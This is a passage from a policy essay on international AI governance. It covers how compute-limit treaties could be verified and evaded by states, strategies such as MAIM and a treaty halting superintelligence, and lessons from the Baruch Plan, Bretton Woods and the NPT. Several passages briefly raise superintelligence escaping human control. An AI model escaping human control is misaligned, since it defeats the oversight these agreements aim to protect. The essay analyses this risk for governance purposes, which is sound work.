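| Sharing knowledge | UN panel and dialogue; summits; International AI Safety Report; OECD; WAICO, once it is running | No right to see unpublished company data |
| Setting standards | International standards bodies; the network of testing institutes | No agreed pass mark for frontier models; China is outside the network |
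| Warning of incidents | The US-China channel; the OECD, from news reports | No deadline or threshold, and no duty to warn other countries |
| Limiting conduct | Council of Europe treaty; the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions | No limit on how powerful a model anyone may train |
| Enforcing limits | The European Commission, for models offered in the EU | No authority over models kept inside a laboratory abroad |

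The last two gaps are related, because governments have little reason to accept a limit that nobody can enforce and no reason to pay for inspectors when there is no limit to enforce. Some enforcement happens at the national level. American officials can attach conditions to a chip licence and check whether a foreign data centre has kept them. But Malaysia cannot send officials to a data centre in Virginia, so these checks protect the United States and give other countries no assurance.

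A duty to warn would need little more than a contact list and a deadline. A limit on training would be much harder to enforce, because governments would first need a way to find out whether somebody had broken it.

### What a hidden training run would need

Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless both have approved its safety tests. A modern AI chip might do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second during training. With 100,000 of them, a developer would reach the limit in about 116 days, and with 1,000 it would need more than 30 years. To break the rule within a year, B would have to hide about 32,000 chips. If each uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the hidden site would draw 64 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 50,000 American homes.

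Most verification proposals focus on compute because 32,000 chips need a building, a power line and a supplier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent kinds of check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

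Monitoring compute becomes less useful over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after signing the agreement, B could build a model as capable as the forbidden one with an eighth of the compute, and would have to hide only 4,000 chips and 8 megawatts of power. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

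### Counting chips and watching power

Under chip accounting, each manufacturer reports the serial number of every advanced chip, each owner reports where it is, and inspectors visit to verify the records. They can inspect a random sample rather than every chip, much as nuclear inspectors do. If an owner has secretly moved 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

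The method misses chips that never entered the register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even if each chip did only 40 percent of the work of a newer one, 140,000 would be more than enough for the forbidden training run if someone could gather them in one place. China also makes its own chips, so the register would need inspectors in Chinese factories. Most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as a party to a treaty, so inspectors would need another way to get Taiwan's records.

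A rival could also use a complete register to work out how many AI models a country could run in a war and which buildings to bomb first. Governments could reduce that risk by depositing the records in encrypted form and revealing only the entries that inspectors picked at random, but the inspectors' visits would still show where some of the chips were.

Inspectors can look for undeclared sites by looking for signs of heavy electricity use. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and substations and detect waste heat without the country's permission. A new 64-megawatt site in open country would be hard to hide, but it would be much easier to hide one inside an aluminium smelter, which can use several hundred megawatts, or to hide several smaller sites joined by fast cables.

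Energy use is a poor guide to what the chips are doing. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. When the chips serve customers, power use is less regular and follows demand. But batteries can hide this difference, and some kinds of training now look much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends most of its time producing answers, which a program then scores. A satellite image reveals little beyond what intelligence agencies already collect, but a precise meter on the power line could show a rival when each training run began, how long it lasted and how often it failed.

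### Inspections and reports from inside the chip

Inspectors need access to declared chips to learn what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors later pick some chips, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show where in its records those weights appear. They then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it gives the same result. A developer that used the chips for a hidden run would have fingerprints it could not explain.

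Existing chips do not do this, so the method needs new firmware or hardware. Baker and colleagues also consider devices outside the chip, such as taps on the cables between servers. A tap can record a sample of the traffic, and inspectors can check whether the declared work would have produced it. A tap doesn't depend on the chipmaker's honesty, which matters a great deal if A makes the chips that B uses.

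Both methods fail if the chips are somewhere the inspectors never go. If inspectors could take the evidence away, these methods would also expose more valuable secrets than any other method here, including a developer's weights, training data and algorithms. The usual answer is to repeat the calculations on a small computer cluster in a sealed room at the site, and to let the cluster report only whether the results match. A and B would both have to trust that cluster. Each would want to examine its chips for hidden functions, but would worry that the other might learn how to get false results past it.

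Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that until this technology is ready, governments can often make up for it with more physical access. If nobody has a reliable tap, for instance, inspectors could live at the data centre and watch the operators work. Governments can therefore wait for better tools or reveal more now, and rivals will probably prefer to wait.

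Chips could also report information about themselves, most simply their rough location. A trusted server sends the chip a signed request and times the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Such a system might have exposed any diversion by Megaspeed much sooner. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

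A location report shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. To report its workload, a chip would have to sign a statement about the program it is running, using a secret key that its owner cannot extract. In October 2025, a team including computer scientists from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen key, the team could also make an Nvidia chip appear to be running in its protected mode when it was not. A government with physical possession of the chips and a large budget could presumably do better, so on-chip reports need to be backed by tamper-proof casings and surprise visits.

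China has its own reason to distrust chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had such functions, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. If international inspectors can use a chip to find its location, American intelligence probably can too. If the chip also needs a renewed licence to keep running, whoever issues the licences could shut down a country's AI in a crisis. Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems need safeguards against such abuse.

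### Whistleblowers

A hidden AI project has to employ people, and any of them might report it. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent with 500 employees but only 22 percent with 50. A cheating government therefore has to keep the number of people involved small. This limit will matter less as AI takes over more research, because a small trusted team with many AI agents could do work that once needed hundreds of engineers.

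The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently. In a country where security services watch staff and punish their families, nearly all employees may keep quiet for the same reason. An American engineer can turn to newspapers, lawyers and members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer has almost nobody. A system that relied heavily on whistleblowers would catch American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, and American negotiators would be right to object. Offering whistleblowers asylum and payment could reduce the imbalance, though Beijing would regard this as recruiting spies.

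Whistleblowers can reveal what no sensor could, such as an order to falsify test results. But they can reveal far more than inspectors need, including military plans and personal data. Some will also be mistaken or have a grudge. An agreement would have to specify which facts employees may report and to whom, and how inspectors would confirm a report without identifying its source.

### How reliable would the checks have to be?

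Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If three methods each miss 40 percent of violations and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss only about 6 percent. But an undeclared site full of smuggled chips would evade the register, the cable taps and the fingerprints all at once. Power monitoring and whistleblowers are valuable mainly because they can still expose such a site.

How reliable verification must be depends on what governments fear. In the stag hunt between A and B, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B is doing the same. Suppose A is 40 percent confident that B is holding back, and a system that catches 70 percent of cheats and raises no false alarms then finds no cheating. A's confidence should rise to 69 percent, so even this imperfect system is enough to change A's choice.

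If A believes that falling behind would put it at B's mercy, it may need to be 95 percent sure that B is complying. Starting from the same 40 percent, it would then need a system that caught more than 96 percent of cheats. No existing system comes close to that rate for hidden training runs. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually achieve high confidence, but much of the equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a government determined to cheat.

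## Which grand strategies for AI have been proposed, and how well do they hold up?

No inspection system can yet make a government nearly certain that a rival is holding back on AI. Scholars and former officials have proposed several strategies for dealing with this problem. Some would have the United States outbuild China, so that China's compliance matters less. Others would threaten to sabotage dangerous projects, or use control of the chip supply to enforce common rules. Most of these writers address American officials, so even the most cooperative plans start from what the US government might accept.

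### Building, bargaining and restraint

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, writing for CSIS, call their strategy "tokenpolitik", after tokens, the fragments of text, sound or image that AI models take in and produce. They want American companies to beat Chinese companies to building the data centres, power plants and models that other countries will rely on. They compare this to earlier contests over canals and satellites. For example, Britain opposed the French-led Suez Canal, then bought Egypt's 44 percent share in 1875 once British trade depended on the route.

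Jensen and Atalan think the US government has most of the tools it needs but no plan that connects them. They want the White House to run a single programme. The State Department would choose priority countries and lead deal teams from its embassies, the Commerce Department would assemble groups of companies, and two government lenders would help pay for power stations, cables and data centres abroad. One regional cluster might combine Turkish builders, Azerbaijani energy and Armenian computing. The plan uses international institutions mainly as channels for American technology. Competing would be expensive, since China announced a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

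Tokenpolitik assumes that a country with American infrastructure will remain in America's orbit. The later history of the Suez Canal is discouraging, because Egypt nationalised it in 1956 and Britain failed to take it back by force. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, similarly warn that if American companies trained advanced models abroad, a host government that disliked American policy could retaliate "with the flick of a switch". Jensen and Atalan could reply that companies can train their best models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. A host that seized a data centre would also lose its supply of American chips. But it could still run Chinese models on the chips it had, so the infrastructure may give America less influence than they hope.

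Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, would protect the American lead in AI through a domestic bargain between the government and AI companies. The government would give the companies more electricity, easier visas for foreign researchers and help against foreign spies. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, and cooperate on safety testing. Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China has added more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month. American companies have the money to build, but they can wait years for permits and grid connections that only governments and utilities can speed up. They also depend on the government for visas, since 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States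 come from abroad.

The institutions in this bargain are mostly domestic, although Buchanan and Collins also want democracies to set technical standards together. Their plan depends on the government and the companies trusting each other, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons gives good reason to doubt they will. Buchanan and Collins anticipated this problem. They wanted the government to follow a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, because its safeguards against domestic surveillance and other abuses would help earn developers' trust. Written limits might have prevented the dispute, but a president can cancel a memorandum at any time, so a law would protect companies better.

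Jensen also wrote the CSIS essay on restraint, with Erica Lonergan, and it fits awkwardly with tokenpolitik. Tokenpolitik is a strategy for outflanking China across several continents, whereas Lonergan and Jensen argue that Chinese AI does not threaten America's existence. To make the homeland safe and prosperous, they would have the government invest in computing and energy at home, regulate AI companies lightly, and use uncrewed aircraft and other machines to shrink the armed forces. Loose economic partnerships between governments, investment funds and companies would take over some of the work of military alliances.

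Restraint relies on nuclear deterrence, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter a great deal if AI could find every submarine or stop nearly every missile. The best answer to this objection is James Fearon's argument that a disarming strike would still be unreliable. Restraint also offers little protection against accidents and misuse. An engineered virus can cross an ocean, and neither lighter regulation nor fewer foreign bases would help stop it.

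### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They fear that the first state to build superintelligence could overwhelm all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They want governments to compete in AI so as not to fall far behind, and to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They also want governments to threaten to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so that none tries. Their name for this form of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

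Suppose country B's spies learn that country A is about to let AI systems do AI research without human involvement, which the strategy calls an intelligence recursion. B tells A to stop. If A continues, B corrupts its training runs with a cyberattack, and if that fails, B may bomb the data centre. A expects this, so it never starts the recursion. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while B would strike before A had attacked anyone.

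Three RAND researchers soon published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. The two countries' intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And because nobody could tell when the danger had become critical, each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might attack by mistake.

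Rehman and his colleagues also argued that A has little to lose by trying, because giving up the project leaves it about as badly off as having B destroy it. Suppose success is worth 10 to A, an attempt costs 2, and sabotage wrecks the project with probability q. A expects 10(1 − q) − 2 from trying and 0 from giving up, so the threat deters it only if q is above 80 percent. If B's attack would also destroy civilian data centres worth 8 to A, the threshold falls to about 44 percent, but B would then be threatening something much closer to an ordinary war.

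Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it is safer to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. They think sabotage is feasible because big data centres are hard to put underground and a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. Finally, they argue that fear of sabotage could lead rivals to accept inspections and verification systems that they would otherwise refuse.

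Their reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from but less so about when to attack. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but laboratories are handing over their research one task at a time. B would have to decide when to risk war, using evidence from inside a laboratory that A was trying to keep secret. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond but also make it easy to put off the decision.

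Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. Both governments would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also gather better intelligence about those programmes, avoid falling far behind and, above all, make their societies harder to damage. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend data centres so that nobody could gain by striking first. This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja advise under MAIM, which is to avoid hardening data centres in ways that a rival might take for the start of a bid for dominance.

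Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives either side overwhelming power. If a sudden breakthrough gave one side that power, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, but as a way to avoid disaster however AI develops. Resilience is useful in either case, since a hospital that can work without its computers is safer from criminals and stray AI agents as well as from China.

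### Plans that put institutions first

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using the West's control of advanced chips to support an international agreement. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep chips and dangerous models from countries that refused to join. The benefits would compensate members for complying with the rules, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. An international organisation would write the safety standards and inspect members, but national governments would enforce the rules. A member that broke them could lose its access to chips. Pax Silica now brings together many of the same countries, but it covers only the supply-chain part of the proposal.

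O'Keefe's plan works only while its members control the chip supply. By his figures, the United States and its democratic allies provide more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value, but the threat of expulsion weakens as China makes better chips. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join. China's membership would make the rules much harder to evade, but it would also give Beijing a say in writing them. O'Keefe admits that governments may also be lenient towards their leading companies and their own military projects. He suggests that members inspect one another, as they already do to check controls on money laundering, but a secret military laboratory would be harder to inspect than a bank.

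William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes that countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) describes the plan as a work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The aims are to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence, to lower the risk that the leading country becomes a dictatorship, and to gain time to make AI safe. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Forethought explains that the United States would make the day-to-day decisions, while the other members would have real influence over only a few decisions.

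The American majority makes the plan easier to accept in Washington, but it gives the other members reason to worry that the United States could take over the project. To make that harder, MacAskill proposes spreading control of the chips and model weights among the members.

China is a harder problem because, under MAIM, rivals should sabotage an American-led monopoly on AGI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the American-backed organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Jensen and Atalan also cite Intelsat, but point out that the Soviet Union sponsored a competing system, Intersputnik. So although Intelsat is good evidence that friendly countries can build and own a technology together, it gives little reason to think their rivals will accept a monopoly.

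In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the joint lab the best researchers and the most compute in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model. Neither could then dominate the other, and neither would have to cut safety work to keep up.

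Either government could still take the joint model, improve it in secret and keep the better version to itself. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory being so well staffed and funded that no secret project could overtake it. But a secret project would begin with everything the joint laboratory had learned, so it would need only a small improvement to get ahead. The joint laboratory would probably narrow the gap between the two countries without removing the temptation to cheat.

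Goldstein and Salib also want the United States and China to have roughly equal compute for running models. In May 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the world's total and China had 15 percent, so the United States would have to give up two fifths of its compute. A government worried about relative gains would almost certainly refuse.

The most demanding proposal is a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties for the most capable models begin. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. The draft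 also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions may be the hardest to enforce, because research is easier to hide than a data centre.

Goldstein and Salib reject any such disarmament. They argue that a country that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools, while one that gives up better AI also gives up medical discoveries and economic growth. Supporters of a halt can reply that existing models would remain in use, and that most firms have barely begun to reorganise around them. That is a good reply if the halt lasts a few years, but a weaker one if it lasts several decades.

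The treaty also depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would probably escape human control. Rivalry alone does not rule out an agreement. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance. But those agreements let both countries keep large arsenals, whereas a halt would require each government to give up the technology that it thinks may decide their rivalry. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

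### Eight possible worlds

Each of these strategies would look wise in some futures and foolish in others. Governments also have less control over their plans than they expect. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that the September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and they expect AI to be even more disruptive.

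Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, propose a way to plan for several futures in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off with systems that are powerful but uneven? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough? Is China racing to build the best models, or planning to imitate them and spread them cheaply?

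A government would ask whether each policy makes sense in the world it thinks most likely. It would then look for ways to avoid disaster in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Sullivan and Feldman favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the answers were changing.

The table applies this method to chip controls and to the US-China incident channel. Sullivan and Feldman directly discuss export controls only for the four worlds where China is racing, so the other entries are inferences from their descriptions.

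| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Chip controls | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Most valuable, since a small lead could be decisive | Vital for accidents and false alarms, but mistrust is at its worst |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Useful in case China starts to race | Useful, mostly for American accidents |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Gain some time, unless China has good chips of its own | Vital, including for warnings about terrorists |
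| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Gain a little time, but may provoke a race | Useful for the same warnings |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Valuable if sales to other countries continue | Useful for cyber and military incidents |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Little need, since the American lead is comfortable | Modestly useful |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possible harm to American sales | Useful, since AI spreads quickly |
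| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Mostly lost income | Modestly useful |

The incident channel is the more robust policy, because it helps at least a little in every world and takes little to keep open. Chip controls could achieve much more in World One but may do harm in Worlds Seven and Eight. Suppose the controls are worth 10 in World One, 4 in Worlds Two and Five, 1 in Worlds Three, Four and Six, and −3 in Worlds Seven and Eight, while the channel is worth 1 in every world. If all eight worlds are equally likely, the controls are worth 1.9 on average, nearly twice as much as the channel. If World One is impossible and the others are equally likely, the controls are worth only 0.7 on average, less than the channel.

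These scores are invented, but they show how much the case for chip controls can depend on one dangerous world. A government that takes World One seriously may reasonably keep the controls even if it thinks that world is unlikely. It can also operate a channel while the controls stay in force. The controls are harder to reverse than they look, as Beijing showed when it limited chip imports in 2026.

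The other strategies also rest on assumptions about which of the eight worlds we are in. Tokenpolitik makes most sense in Worlds Seven and Eight, where rivals can copy every breakthrough and the country that spreads its systems most widely gains the most. Restraint suits Worlds Six and Eight, and MAIM has a purpose only in the first four. The world of late 2026 does not neatly match any of the eight, because China can copy American models much more easily than it can get the chips to run them.

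The eight worlds leave out the important question of whether anyone could control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a question about whether superintelligence, if achievable, would be beneficial or dangerous. That would split each of the first four worlds in two, making twelve in all. In the four new worlds where nobody can control superintelligence, chip controls would help only if the United States slowed down too, and a treaty to halt development would look much more attractive than in the original eight.

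### Choosing between goals

Sullivan and Feldman take the goal as given, namely American security, prosperity and democratic values, and vary the circumstances. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare strategies with different goals. They describe six archetypes, or simplified models, from which a government could build a full strategy. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists them as follows:

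- lead the world in AI technology, responsibly
- spread AI quickly through the American economy
- put the United States at the centre of global AI networks
- make AI safe at home
- share the benefits among Americans
- share the benefits with the rest of the world

Some of these goals conflict. Chip controls may protect a technological lead, but they encourage foreign customers to look for other suppliers, which makes it harder to be the centre of a global network. Strict licensing could make AI safer but slow its spread.

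Mazarr and Agachi also recommend "no-regret steps", measures worth taking before a government has settled on a complete strategy. Mazarr's other work for RAND gives some likely candidates. He says that to succeed in the AI era, a country needs officials who understand AI, wider AI skills across society, a more reliable information environment, less bureaucracy, and AI applications that widen opportunity. A government could start on all of these without knowing whether superintelligence is near or what China intends.

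However, these are all domestic measures, which a country can take without any other government's agreement. Among measures that need a rival's cooperation, an incident channel comes closest to the same standard, because it is useful whichever of the six goals a government prefers. A limit on training does not meet that standard, because a government that put technological leadership first would regret accepting the limit if China cheated, and might regret it even if China complied.

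## What makes an international bargain outlast the governments that made it?

An agreement on AI would probably have to last through several American elections and a change of leader in Beijing. A government can promise what it will do during its own term, but it cannot control its successors, who may want different things or lead a country that has become strong enough to demand better terms.

American policy has changed with the government several times. Barack Obama's administration made a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Trump's officials dropped the Biden administration's worldwide rule on chip exports after about four months. According to *The Rules-Based International Order*, Biden and his officials publicly invoked the rules-based order hundreds of times, while Trump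 did not think it was his government's job to defend it. Treaties are harder to make, because two thirds of the Senate must approve them, but a president can leave them almost as easily. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from a 30-year-old missile defence treaty with Moscow after six months' notice, without a Senate vote.

### The promises of a rising state

Even if the same leaders stayed in office forever, a country that expected to grow stronger would find it hard to make a believable promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) uses it to explain why two countries sometimes fight when both know a peaceful deal would leave them better off.

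Suppose countries A and B divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would settle the division for good but destroy a fifth of the benefits. A has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so war is worth 56 a year to A, or 560 over the ten years. A year from now the odds will be reversed, and B will be able to demand at least 56 a year, which leaves A with at most 44. Even if B lets A keep everything in the first year, A can expect no more than 496 from peace, so it attacks now. A permanent split of 60 to 40 would have been better than war for both. B would promise that split today, but A knows that B will have no reason to honour it next year.

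The outcome depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, A could expect 640 from peace and would not attack. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same failure in preventive wars, in surprise attacks and in disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI agreement that gave a rival chips or research could cause the same problem, because the concession itself would make the rival stronger.

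Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that worries about relative gains also stem from a commitment problem. A state worries about its rival gaining more because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the difference later, when the state may be too weak to retaliate.

### Accepting limits while ahead

A leading country that expects to lose its lead can offer rules while it is still strong. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that the United States built so many institutions after 1945, instead of dominating weaker countries or withdrawing, because it was trading some freedom of action for lasting influence. The rules suited the United States and could keep serving its interests after its lead had shrunk. Weaker countries accepted them, instead of waiting for American power to decline and then bargaining for more, because the institutions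 made it less likely that the United States would dominate or abandon them in the meantime.

Ikenberry expects this exchange to work best when power is very unequal and the countries are democracies. A dominant state can give up short-term gains, and an open political system lets foreigners see its decisions coming and try to influence them. Britain tried something similar with Europe's monarchies in 1815, but a proposed general security guarantee failed because the governments could not make binding commitments. The Russian tsar's foreign policy, for example, was highly personal and eccentric.

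The usual objection is that strong states leave institutions when it suits them. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a published exchange of letters, Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Randall Schweller consider how much institutions can bind states. Schweller argues that an institution is either a tool of strong states or independent of them, and that an independent one is too weak to hold them. Jervis agrees that institutions rarely stop a major power at the moment of decision, but he thinks they can change what it wants and is able to do long before then. West Germany had no nuclear weapons to consider using in a crisis, partly because NATO had already met many of its needs for security and status. Lower tariffs under the GATT increased trade, and with it the number of people at home who wanted more.

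On AI, the United States and its allies largely meet Ikenberry's two conditions, but the United States and China do not, because China is not a democracy and its models are only months behind. This small lead gives Washington a reason to agree on rules soon, before it has less to offer. It also gives Beijing a reason to wait, if Chinese leaders expect to catch up.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made an offer of this kind in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose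 of those it had.

The order of these steps created a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile, and then trust a later American government to destroy the stockpile. Moscow instead proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then negotiate controls. That would have required Washington to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to make a bomb, and the Soviets would not.

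The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another also blames growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. It is therefore unclear whether a fairer offer would have succeeded, but the case shows that Ikenberry's exchange can fail when the weaker side expects to catch up within a few years. China could respond the same way to MacAskill's plan for an American-led AGI project.

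### Bretton Woods and the Marshall Plan

American offers to other market economies did much better. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and designed a monetary system. The United States would exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and other countries would keep their currencies at fixed rates to the dollar. A country with a lasting imbalance in its payments could change its rate after consulting the new International Monetary Fund, which could also lend it money to get through a shortage.

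These loans were far too small for Europe's needs after the war. Under the Marshall Plan, from 1948 to 1951, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants, a sum close to 5 percent of American output in 1948. The United States also tolerated European restrictions on American goods while factories recovered. In return, the recipients had to plan their recovery together and reduce trade barriers among themselves. Washington gained customers and allies against the Soviet Union, which refused to take part and kept its satellites out.

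*Crisis of the Old Order* credits this American-led system with reopening the world economy, and notes that former enemies West Germany and Japan became its second- and third-largest economies. The aid was only part of the reason. The economic historians Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen found that the investment it paid for was too small to speed up growth much, and thought the policies that came with it mattered more.

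The gold promise lasted until 15 August 1971. By then foreign governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover, and President Nixon stopped the exchange without consulting them. He also put a temporary 10 percent surcharge on imports to press other countries to change their exchange rates. Schweller's view fits this episode well, since the strongest member broke the central rule as soon as it became too expensive. But the International Monetary Fund found new work lending to countries in crisis and still operates more than fifty years later. Governments already had a staff, a pool of money and a habit of working together, so they lost less by changing the Fund's task than they would have by closing it.

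Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, describes the postwar order as a set of political bargains that the United States and its partners renewed over the decades. On that account, the order lasted because governments kept revising it, and no single bargain had to be permanent.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The inspections cost the agency's regular budget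 roughly €150 million a year, which is little by military standards. The larger burden falls on countries that could build a bomb and choose not to.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years because countries such as West Germany and Italy did not want to give up the bomb permanently on terms they might regret. That gave the members without nuclear weapons some leverage in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend it. They agreed to make it permanent, and in return the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a target of finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators met the target, although the ban has still not entered into force.

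Since then, members without nuclear weapons have had no expiry date to use as leverage. A review conference still meets about every five years, but the treaty continues whatever happens there. On 22 May 2026 the latest conference ended without an agreed document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) attributes the failure to this resistance as well as the war. *Cracks in the Foundation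 of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to follow through.

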